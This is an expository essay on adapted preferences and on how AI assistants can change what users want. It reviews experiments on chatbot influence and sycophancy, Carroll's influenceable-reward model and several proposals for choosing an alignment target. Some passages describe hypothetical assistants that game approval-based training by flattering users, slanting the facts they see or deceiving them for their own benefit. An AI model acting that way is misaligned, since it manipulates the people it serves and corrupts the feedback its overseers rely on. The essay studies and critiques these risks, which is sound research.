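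For the woman who keeps house, a fair test would have to make the course a real option. Someone would need to pay her bus fare, look after the children and make sure her husband wouldn't punish her for going. She could then attend for a month before deciding. If she chose to go back to keeping house, her preference would have passed a test it could easily have failed.

Even a generous job offer can create a preference as well as reveal one, since an enthusiastic recruiter can make a dull job sound exciting. Asking the person again after a year in the job would help tell the two apart. The risk of creating a preference is greater when the assistant that measures a person's preferences also decides which options they see.

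### Deciding whose preferences to question

Nobody can run such a test on every preference, so researchers need to know which ones to check. Khader suggests looking for preferences that both conflict with a person's basic well-being and formed under unjust conditions. This excludes an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango, because it does her no harm, and a wealthy climber's taste for dangerous mountains, because injustice didn't produce it.

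Applying this answer requires a view of what people need to flourish, which none of the three premises supplies. Nussbaum relies on a list of central goods. Khader thinks a vague and minimal idea of flourishing is enough, and worries more about outsiders who fail to recognise flourishing in unfamiliar forms. Outsiders can also treat well-being as a single quantity and miss the trade-offs people face. For example, a woman may value both her wages and peace at home, and give up the wages because she can't have both.

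A designer could use Khader's view of flourishing to decide whom to offer more options first, and then accept people's responses, even when they consider the alternatives and decline them.

Disability shows why this restraint matters. Begon cites growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many people without disabilities find this so surprising that they attribute it to adaptation. Begon warns that this explanation lets them keep their original opinion by discounting the people who know most about disability. Discounting them can also be an injustice in itself, since disabled people already struggle to be heard.

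The evidence from history and from wider options often supports these reports. Unlike the woman in the example, people who became disabled as adults have lived both ways. Some disabled people refuse cures that doctors offer them, so their preference persisted when they had more options.

Begon accepts that a particular preference may still be adaptive. A deaf person might prefer a life without music because of influences they would reject if they knew about them, but many hearing people's tastes have similar origins. Someone who has faced prejudice from employers might decide that meaningful work doesn't matter and devote themselves to hobbies. That can be a sensible way to live with the prejudice, but it doesn't excuse the employers. Researchers should therefore ask people how they feel about their condition separately from how they feel about the way others treat them, since a deaf woman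 may be entirely content to be deaf and furious that her college won't pay for an interpreter.

### When an adapted preference has become good for someone

Suppose the history shows that the woman's preference was adaptive. At twelve she lost a chance she would have taken, and everything she now values developed around that loss. That doesn't mean a system should try to undo the preference.

*Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (Terlazzo, 2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change people so much that what they adapted to becomes better for them than the alternative. Judged from before the change, they might still have been better off taking a different path and becoming someone else. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

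If the woman is now fifty-eight, she has spent forty years becoming good at running a large household. Her friendships and her standing in the family depend on it, and she might find bookkeeping lonely. Her assistant should still mention the course, because she may want to take it, but it has little reason to keep pressing her if she says no.

Her granddaughter, who is twelve, says she wants exactly the same life. She hasn't built anything around that preference yet, and leaving school would make it much harder for her to change her mind. An assistant helping with her homework should take what she says seriously and keep teaching her algebra.

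## Keeping the evidence sound when an AI system can change what people want

An AI assistant that talks to someone every day can change what they want, as families, employers and drugs can. Its developers may also have trained it on users' answers, which these changes can affect. If they reward it whenever users approve of its suggestions, it can get more reward by making better suggestions or by making users easier to please. Training strengthens whichever behavior increases reward, even if nobody intended the second.

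Suppose such an assistant plans the evenings of the woman who watches the video feed. Under the endorsement premise, its developers would reward it when she says, after thinking it over, that she approves of the plan. The assistant could get more reward by telling her every night that she has earned a rest, until she believes it. Under the informed-desire premise, they would reward it when she still wants the plan after seeing the facts. But if the assistant chooses which facts she sees, it could pick the ones that favor its plan.

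On the enjoyment premise, they would reward the AI system for her ratings of pleasantness. A device connected to her brain could stimulate pleasure directly. Software could raise her ratings more simply, by praising her or by showing her dull videos for a week so that an ordinary one seems delightful. It could also make the alternative less pleasant, for example by pointing out how rarely her friend asks about her day.

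### Experiments on AI systems and users' preferences

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. They then assigned partners largely at random for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The chat shifted people's choices regardless of which partner they had originally wanted.

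In a longer trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The change depended on what they had talked about.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
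|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group makes it unlikely that the passage of time or familiarity with ChatGPT explains the shift. But the trial had enrolled 2,539 people, and those who dropped out or missed too many tasks may have reacted differently.

Some of this change could be learning. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human partner but got the chatbot later rated its emotional support about as highly as people who chose the chatbot had expected to rate it. After trying it, they found it better than they had thought. On the informed-desire premise, their new preference may be a better guide than their old one.

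A second trial is harder to explain that way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and finished the month more inclined to seek AI companionship (by 5.8 points). Their emotional and social health was no better. If they had only been learning how much they enjoyed the warm versions, their interest should have faded along with the enjoyment.

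The researchers classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because a quarter of people would fit the description if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. A more informative result is that about one more person fitted the description for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later.

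In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot (which affirmed whatever users thought), a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory. But a similar change could lower the woman's pleasantness rating for calling her friend even if the calls stayed the same, and a system that relied on her ratings would then suggest fewer calls.

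When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a model on such choices would teach it to flatter users.

### Treating preferences as part of the state

Micah Carroll and colleagues give a formal model of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the state of the world, s, and a fixed reward function scores what happens. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a can change both, with probability

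T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person can score the same action differently before and after it changes them.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally scores the system's inaction at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores seeing them at 100 and inaction at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. Here are the totals for two policies over two steps.

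| Whose preferences supply the scores | Do nothing twice | Show theories twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 20 | −200 |
| Bob's at each step, as they change | 20 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end, under that policy | 20 | 200 |

Leaving him alone scores 220 points higher than the theories by his initial preferences, but 180 points lower by his final ones. It also scores higher when each step is scored as it happens, but only slightly. With a third step, the theories score higher, by 100 to 30, because the believer has had time to make up for the first bad score.

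Carroll and colleagues compare the step-by-step rule to recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time. They compare the final rule to RLHF, because people rate an answer after reading it, and by then the answer may have flattered or misled them.

### Choosing when to ask

Using the initial preferences protects Bob only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a believer, the same rule would keep showing him theories and would convert him back if he recovered on his own. The rule also doesn't prevent a system from changing people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that relied only on his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

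*The Desire Machine* considers an extreme case of this choice, a machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that happens. If we go by your later desires, you should enter it, because they will all be satisfied. Your present desires count against entering, but they also count against nearly every other change of desire, since people who stop wanting something usually stop pursuing it. By that standard, a child who wants to be an astronaut should never grow out of it. The paper's solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more its object is worth wanting. This gives a sensible answer about the machine, but it requires a standard of what is worth wanting that doesn't depend on what people actually want.

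The scores alone can't settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants to be nudged again, even at times when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

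The two cases may differ in what Diana and Bob would have said beforehand about being changed. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knows she doesn't feel like exercising when she is on the couch, whereas Bob never asked anyone to alter his beliefs. The model cannot directly represent a preference about moving from one cognitive state to another, which is an acknowledged limitation, but a researcher can still ask people about such preferences.

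### Accepting only what every version of the person would accept

Carroll and colleagues also propose a criterion that avoids choosing a time. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to R_θ and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

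The criterion allows some influence. If every version of the woman would be glad to learn that her friend has moved back to town, the assistant may tell her, even if the news changes how she wants to spend her evenings.

But the criterion often permits only inaction. Under Bob's original preferences, doing nothing scores 20 points over two steps and any policy that shows him a theory scores less, so every such policy fails. Doing nothing passes automatically because the criterion compares it with itself. It passes even though the believer scores it at −200, the lowest total possible.

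The test becomes harder to pass as the number of versions of a person that a system could bring about grows. If each of 20 versions had an independent 90% chance of finding a policy at least as good as inaction, all 20 would do so only about 12% of the time. Some of those versions might exist only if the system manipulated the person. For example, Bob the believer, who will never exist if the system behaves well, might veto a lesson on checking sources.

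It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. For a video feed, it could mean a blank screen or a list of the newest posts, and a policy might be better than one but not the other. Carroll and colleagues accept these difficulties and suggest that, where no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a companion chatbot but less helpful for a tutor, whose purpose is to change the student.

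### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The woman might want to watch the feed, aim to be asleep by eleven, think of herself as a loyal friend and value kindness. The system is meant to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, within several constraints.

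The first constraint limits conflict between the layers over the whole history of the interaction, τ:

J_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh.

D_coh is large when the layers favour incompatible actions, as when the woman's want keeps her up past eleven. The state sₜ covers her circumstances and beliefs, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designer will tolerate.

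The next constraint concerns reflective endorsement:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with the history when they look back on it with their final preferences, θ_T. It is high if they think a readily available alternative would have been better. The designer chooses the tolerance, ε_refl.

Bob's case shows that this constraint detects manipulation that wears off but not manipulation that lasts. Suppose his dissatisfaction, D_refl, is the gap between the score he finally gives the actual history and the score he gives the best available alternative. If the system shows him theories twice, he gives the actual history 200, the highest possible score, so his dissatisfaction is 0. It is also 0 if the system leaves him alone, so both policies pass, however strict the tolerance. If the system shows him theories once and then stops, he returns to his original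 state and scores the actual history at −90 and the best alternative at 20, so his dissatisfaction is 110.

The constraint on conflict doesn't close this gap, because a system that changed Bob's goals, identity and values to match his new appetite for conspiracy theories would leave him with less inner conflict than one that changed only the appetite. *The Desire Machine* makes the related point that someone with no desires at all has perfectly coherent desires.

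Kanwal and Tran therefore need their separate limits on influence. These compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ).

Here d measures distance. The designer caps Δ at each step and also caps its sum over time. If the woman's desire to call her friend would stay at 58 without the assistant but falls to 56, 54, 52 and 50 over four weeks with it, the gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A cap of 10 on each gap would allow all four, but a cap of 15 on their sum would rule out the fourth, which brings the sum to 20.

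The formula compares averages, which can hide large effects. If preferences are numbers, an assistant that is equally likely to raise her desire by 20 points or lower it by 20 would have a Δ of zero. A designer should also compare the full range of outcomes.

Another constraint is that the system must not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would protect Bob if the theories are false. It wouldn't stop an assistant from changing the woman's mind with a slanted selection of truths, unless she drew a false conclusion from them.

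The limits on influence are the main protection against lasting manipulation, and they depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves harm such as addiction or discrimination. For the woman who left school at twelve, staying close to a baseline of no intervention would preserve whatever effects hardship had on her preferences.

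### A procedure for testing influence

To estimate how much a system has changed people, researchers need to know what those people wanted before and what they would have wanted without it. They could proceed as follows.

1. Record what people endorse before they use the system. Researchers should ask for a stated meta-choice and also whether people would want a system to change it. A later comparison can detect that the answers have moved, but not why, and some people will have no settled view of a system they haven't tried. Researchers should also collect the later answer before showing anyone their earlier one. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants reread their own description, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 488 of 530 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Some may have agreed because it was easier than writing a new one.

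2. Randomly assign some people to a comparison group that doesn't use the system, and ask them the same questions on the same dates. This helps separate the system's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. It can miss effects that cancel out across individuals, or that reach the comparison group. If the woman is in that group but her friend starts using the assistant and stops calling, her evenings will change too.

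3. Have someone other than the system collect the answers. An assistant could otherwise ask just after a compliment, or word the question to suit itself. An independent interviewer prevents this, but can't undo a change that the woman brings to the interview. The protection also weakens if developers use the interviewer's results as a reward in training, so they should keep some of the answers out of training altogether.

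4. Ask again after a period without the system. If approval rises from 50 to 70 during use and falls to 53 after a month away, most of the rise depended on continued contact. Researchers should ask more than once during that month, because the first answers may reflect the loss. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about conversations ending rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. This step can't tell whether a lasting change came from education or manipulation.

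Asking people what they want can also create the preference researchers are trying to measure. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's expressed preferences depend on how a question is worded and whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants quieter evenings may then start to notice how loud her evenings are.

Researchers can estimate this effect by asking half of each group only at the end. Here are invented results for the share of people who approve of letting the assistant plan their evenings.

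| Group | Asked before and after | Asked only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 64% | 58% |
| Did not use it | 46% | 44% |

Answering the first question raised approval by 6 percentage points among users and 2 among non-users. Using the assistant raised it by 18 points among people who had answered that question and 14 among those who hadn't. The better estimate for ordinary users is 14, because nobody interviews them first. The final question could still have influenced everyone, so researchers should also look at something people do without being asked, such as turning the planner off.

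Suppose the woman's approval has risen and stays high after a month away. The researcher can tell her how much other users changed and what the developers rewarded the assistant for, then ask whether she still approves. This is the test that Colburn's account of covert influence suggested for adapted preferences. If she withdraws her approval, the developers have good reason to stop relying on it, but if she still approves, they have some reason to serve her current preferences.

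Her answer doesn't show that the developers should change the next user in the same way. As Terlazzo argued about adaptation, a change can be bad for someone from their standpoint before it and good from their standpoint afterward. The next user hasn't changed yet. Before giving that user the assistant, the developers should explain how it tends to change people and ask whether the user wants that.

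## Choosing a target when the premises disagree

Suppose researchers have followed that procedure with the woman who watches the feed, and her answers held up. Different evenings can still score highest on different measures, even when the measurements are sound. The completed example below again uses invented scores from 0 to 100.

| Activity | Endorsement | Informed choice | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
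| Watching a video feed | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| Calling a friend | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| Practising the piano | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The endorsement score is her average approval of being drawn to each activity. The informed-choice score is how strongly she favours each activity after seeing her viewing history and trying a week without the feed. The liking score comes from a second month of pleasantness ratings, which were a little higher than the earlier 34, 71 and 46 but in the same order.

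The feed came first on all three original channels, with scores around 80. It now comes last in every column, so a developer who accepts any of the three premises has a reason to promote the other activities ahead of it. The premises disagree only about whether calling the friend or practising the piano ranks higher. She approves slightly more of practising, but she enjoys the calls far more and narrowly prefers them when informed.

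### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is to pick one premise and ignore the others. Endorsement favours the piano, while informed choice and liking favour the friend. This rule suits a designer who is confident that one premise is correct, but the designer also has to accept what that premise implies in other cases, such as giving the willing addict the drug.

A second rule promotes only activities that score at least 50 on all three measures. This excludes the feed and admits the friend and the piano. It prevents great pleasure from making up for strong disapproval, which seems right for a drug that someone enjoys but hates wanting. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff. The piano passes with a liking score of exactly 50, and would have failed with the earlier score of 46. A cutoff of 60 admits only the friend, and 66 admits nothing. When two activities pass, the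 designer needs another rule to choose between them.

A third rule takes a weighted average. With weights of 0.4 for endorsement and 0.3 for each of the others, the friend's score is

0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.3 × 80 = 71.5.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Endorsement alone | Piano |
| Informed choice alone | Friend |
| Liking alone | Friend |
| At least 50 on all three | Friend and piano |
| Average with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | Friend 71.5, piano 65, feed 35.5 |

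The feed scores lowest on all three premises, so no choice of weights can put it first. If endorsement has weight w and the other two premises share the rest equally, the friend scores 70w + 72.5(1 − w) and the piano scores 80w + 55(1 − w). The piano therefore wins only when w is above 7/11 (about 0.64), that is, when endorsement has more than 1.75 times the combined weight of the other two premises.

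The weights could be either the shares that endorsement, informed choice and enjoyment each contribute to a good life, or the designer's probabilities that each premise is the correct one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel discusses a similar use of probabilities for choosing between moral theories, and objects that other people may reasonably hold different probabilities and have no reason to accept the result.

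The best argument for averaging adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains the theorem, which is about combining the preferences of several people, but we can replace the people with premises. Suppose the system and each premise rank all options, including gambles, as expected utility theory requires. Suppose also that the system ranks one option above another whenever every premise does. Then the system's ranking must come from a weighted sum of the premises' scores. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it doesn't apply if a premise leaves some options unranked.

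Averages are also convenient for training. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning suits theories in which the goal is to maximize something. Cutoffs are harder to enforce, because the methods available when he wrote in 2020 tended to satisfy constraints only approximately.

### Whether ten points mean the same on every scale

Averaging assumes that, before weighting, ten points of endorsement are worth as much as ten points of liking. Nothing in the measurements supports this. The researcher chose to run both scales from 0 to 100, but endorsement and liking have no common unit.

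Moving a scale's zero point doesn't affect which activity has the highest average, because it adds the same amount to all three, but changing the size of the scale's unit can. With the weights above, the friend scores 6.5 points higher than the piano. If each point of endorsement were worth more than about 2.6 points on the other scales, the piano would score higher.

The researcher could ask the woman how much pleasure she would give up to spend an hour on something she approves of more. Her answer would set an exchange rate between pleasure and approval, but the answer is itself a preference, so using it would put her own judgement above the hedonist's measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that people willingly trade off different values in narrow settings, such as quality against cost when buying groceries. Choosing how to spend Thursday evening is fairly close to such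 a setting, but deciding whether to leave the country for a job is much further from it.

If the scales aren't comparable, each premise supplies only a ranking. All three rankings put the feed last, so we can still say it is worst, but we can't say whether the friend or the piano is better overall. Counting premises favors the friend two to one, but it treats a 5-point lead on informed choice as equal to a 30-point lead on liking.

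Counting can also go in circles. Suppose the rankings were these instead:

- Endorsement: piano, friend, feed.
- Informed choice: friend, feed, piano.
- Liking: feed, piano, friend.

The piano would beat the friend by two to one, the friend would beat the feed, and the feed would beat the piano. As Gabriel notes, social choice theorists have shown that every rule for combining separate rankings into a consistent one violates some mild and reasonable-looking condition. Their results concern voters, but the same difficulty arises with premises.

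### When to measure again, ask or leave the choice open

More evidence is worth collecting when a realistic error could change what the assistant does. The piano's liking score is a good candidate for more ratings if the designer uses a cutoff of 50. Suppose single ratings typically vary by 15 points around her true average. An average of twenty ratings then has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the rise from 46 to 50 could easily be chance. Eighty ratings would halve the error, but they would not help anyone choose the weights.

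If the scores are accurate and still conflict, the assistant should usually ask. It could tell her that she approves slightly more of practising but enjoys the calls much more, and ask which she would like tonight. She may know something the scores leave out, for example that she is playing at a wedding on Saturday or that her friend has had a bad week.

Asking her favors endorsement and informed choice over enjoyment, because her answer is a choice she makes after learning about the conflict. A hedonist could object that she may choose the piano and have a less pleasant hour, but that loss is small and she can choose differently tomorrow. The case for asking is weaker when a craving is likely to determine the answer. For someone trying to quit drinking, the assistant should rely on what they said on a calmer day.

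Sometimes she will think about it and still not know which evening is better. The two may be equally good, or they may be too different to compare. A small improvement to one of them can help tell these apart. If she learns that her friend has just come back from Peru with good stories, the call becomes slightly better, which should break a tie. If she is still torn, the evenings probably weren't equally good to begin with.

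The assistant can then list both activities, vary their order and let her decide. This leaves the assistant able to act, unlike the rule that accepted only what every version of a person would accept. She can also practise for half an hour and then call her friend, which isn't an option if a designer insists on choosing one activity.

### Goods that don't depend on her attitudes

All three premises make a person's good depend on her own attitudes or feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, made famous by John Rawls, that challenges this view. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Suppose she also approves of this desire and loves the counting. All three premises then support helping her count.

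Many people would still think that her life could be going better. Objective list theories can explain why, since counting grass brings her little knowledge, friendship or achievement. Their best argument is that people want to do things like write a great novel because they think doing so is worthwhile, rather than thinking it worthwhile because they want it. If that is right, desires respond to what is good and can't be what makes it good.

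Gabriel gives a fairly typical list that includes health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks people disagree less about such goods than about what it is rational to pursue. The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. On this approach, clean water would matter to Nussbaum's villagers whether or not they had complained about lacking it. For the woman with the piano, an assistant might find a teacher she can afford and make sure her friend's new number is in her phone, then let her decide what to do with the evening.

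Critics call these theories elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. If the woman hated the piano, it would be hard to believe that an hour of scales was good for her just because musical skill was on a list. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting an item only when the person also wants or enjoys it. This compromise is attractive, but a designer who adopts it still has to measure wanting and liking. The list also doesn't determine whether friendship or skill should take priority on Thursday.

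Another reply is that a theory of what is good for people doesn't determine what anyone may do to them. Someone could believe that practising is best for the woman and also that nobody should push her into it. That answers the charge of bossiness, but the developer still has to decide what the assistant promotes.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, try to solve this problem by letting users decide. They want AI systems to support flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction with life. They also worry about paternalism, so users would choose their own targets, and could choose a system that just follows instructions. A part of flourishing then has authority over a particular user because she chose it. This is close to the endorsement premise, except that she endorses a setting on the assistant rather than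 each desire.

### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system with a particular role should meet the standards for that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant. This doesn't require a theory of what makes users' lives good, just as an accountant can serve clients well without one.

The paper's best argument is that developers already aim at a standard and treat people's ratings as evidence about it. When people rate a model's answers for RLHF, they mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they want for their own lives.

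What an assistant should do with the same scores can depend on its role. A good piano tutor asks the woman to repeat the bar she got wrong, even though she would enjoy a phone call more. A good evening planner mentions both practising and the call. Neither needs to know that the friend averaged 71.5. According to the paper, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and respects both the person's values and other people.

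*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes such a role in detail for Anthropic's models. The model should consider what users are asking for, their underlying goals, the standards they would take for granted, their right to make their own decisions and their long-term well-being. It should balance these by judgement, without fixed weights. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

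These considerations can conflict. Suppose the woman tells her planner that she wants to be asleep by eleven, then asks for the feed at midnight. Respecting her decision favours showing it, but her well-being and stated goal count against it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle cases like this, and cites findings that principles conflict or fail to decide between answers in a substantial portion of preference-labelling data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) similarly criticises current methods for leaving annotators much unexamined freedom to rank conflicting principles.

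One remedy is to infer the ranking from behaviour. If a planner with these scores sent the woman to the piano on nine evenings out of ten, it would be acting roughly as if endorsement had a weight above 0.64, whatever its written principles. Razeghi adds that auditors need to examine a deployed model's answers, because a test on other text can miss the problem.

Role standards can also be bad. In the 1950s, many bosses expected a good secretary to fetch coffee and lie about the boss's whereabouts. Companion chatbots have hardly any settled standards, and people who try to write some will ask whether users end up better off, so they will need a bridging premise. The proposal does let them choose one under better conditions, because they can argue about a role in public before a system applies it in millions of private conversations.

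### Recording the reasons behind a choice

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that all these methods begin with data that are too thin. A preference ranking shows that the woman puts the feed first, but not whether she is lonely, curious or hooked. The informed-desire premise relies on better information to settle this, but a ranking doesn't show which information she needs, so the standard for choosing it has to come from elsewhere.

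Writing values down as plain text isn't enough either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the material without revealing the answers. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values. Such a model might accept a value only if someone considers it part of living well, and not merely a means to something else. It might also check the value against real social practices, test whether it holds up across different situations, or require evidence that it improves on the value it replaces.

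The most developed example comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first answered that the Bible forbids it, but on reflection they considered whether she could talk to trusted, more experienced people and connect the decision to her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value didn't win.

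A similar interview could help the woman. She might say that she calls her friend to find out how the friend is really doing, and plays the piano to hear herself improve. The assistant would then know that a quick exchange of jokes is a poor substitute for the call, which it couldn't learn from a score of 70.

The method still needs a normative premise. Someone must have a view about which attitudes matter to decide that her reason for calling counts and her craving for the feed doesn't. The view here is close to Watson's distinction between what people value and what merely moves them. People can also judge a process fair without being better off when a system follows it. An interviewer can put ideas into people's heads, which is also a risk with the reflective dialogues that Blair and colleagues tested. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

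### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to settle some matters before consulting anyone's preferences. They think AI systems should be as competent as possible at solving a user's problem without violating factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness, even when doing so would produce better results.

The paper's best argument is for treating honesty as a limit. Training a system on approval rewards flattery, but training it on results can teach it to deceive people for their own benefit. It might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits gets patients to take their pills, or that overpraising a runner keeps her training for a marathon. If honesty were just one item in a weighted average, a large enough benefit would justify such lies, whereas a limit rules them out. The woman's planner couldn't invent a message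 from her friend to get her off the feed, even if she would love the call that followed.

The floor leaves open the choice between the friend and the piano. Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's own goal, and hold that people can legitimately disagree about which goal to choose when no outside standard settles it. Their proposal therefore limits how a system may pursue a target, but leaves most of the choice of target to something else, such as the three premises.

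Critics can object that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than popularity. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against the facts, and honesty against what the model itself represents as true. This makes the floor easier to test, but it doesn't explain why these standards deserve priority, since many unimportant things can also be measured objectively. Kazeev and Phan also argue that people want these qualities in an AI when they reflect on it, which applies the endorsement premise to the system's behaviour.

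The floor may also be too low. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment, which is still lawful at home in over 130 jurisdictions. Suppose a father in one of them asks for advice on hitting his son. Accuracy requires the system to tell him about the harm, but if he already knows and still wants advice, the four standards don't clearly require it to refuse. Kazeev and Phan say separate safety limits on lawful but harmful help would stay in place. Those limits have to protect the son, because a measurement of what is good for his father doesn't include the son's interests.

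### When other people are affected

Suppose the developers had the correct account of the woman's good and measured it perfectly. They might know that calling her friend at ten tonight would be best for her, but her friend works early shifts and goes to bed at nine.

In his 2020 paper, Gabriel argues that something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to do it. Stealing is an example. Groups face the same limit, since punishing an innocent person would be wrong even if it prevented a riot. A system that acts for someone has no more entitlement than that person does. If the woman wants lessons from a teacher with one free slot, her assistant could get it for her by telling the teacher that the other applicant had dropped out. That lie would be wrong even if every score in her table supported the lessons.

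A designer could choose a target that takes account of people other than the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether developers should consider only the user or also include everyone else's preferences, goals and well-being. Gabriel points out that including others requires a way to weigh people's competing claims and a decision about who counts, which might extend to animals and people not yet born. Some things, such as the natural world, may also matter apart from anyone's interests.

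Adding up everyone's good can still give the wrong answer. Suppose nightly calls raise the woman's average evening from 65 to 71.5 but lower her friend's from 60 to 56. The total rises by 2.5, so a system that maximized it would arrange a call every night. Yet the friend has a right to turn her phone off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving some people a veto. For example, copyright holders could block a use that most people would enjoy. The friend's veto could be a rule against calls after nine, which the assistant follows even when a later call would raise the total.

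Gabriel favours principles that combine directions from the user with limits of this kind. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else. Claude's constitution similarly separates the people the model acts for from others whose interests it should also weigh. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that the right target is a set of principles produced by fair processes.

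Fairness matters because people reasonably disagree about morality. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. One alternative is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already share for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most choices open, whereas rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

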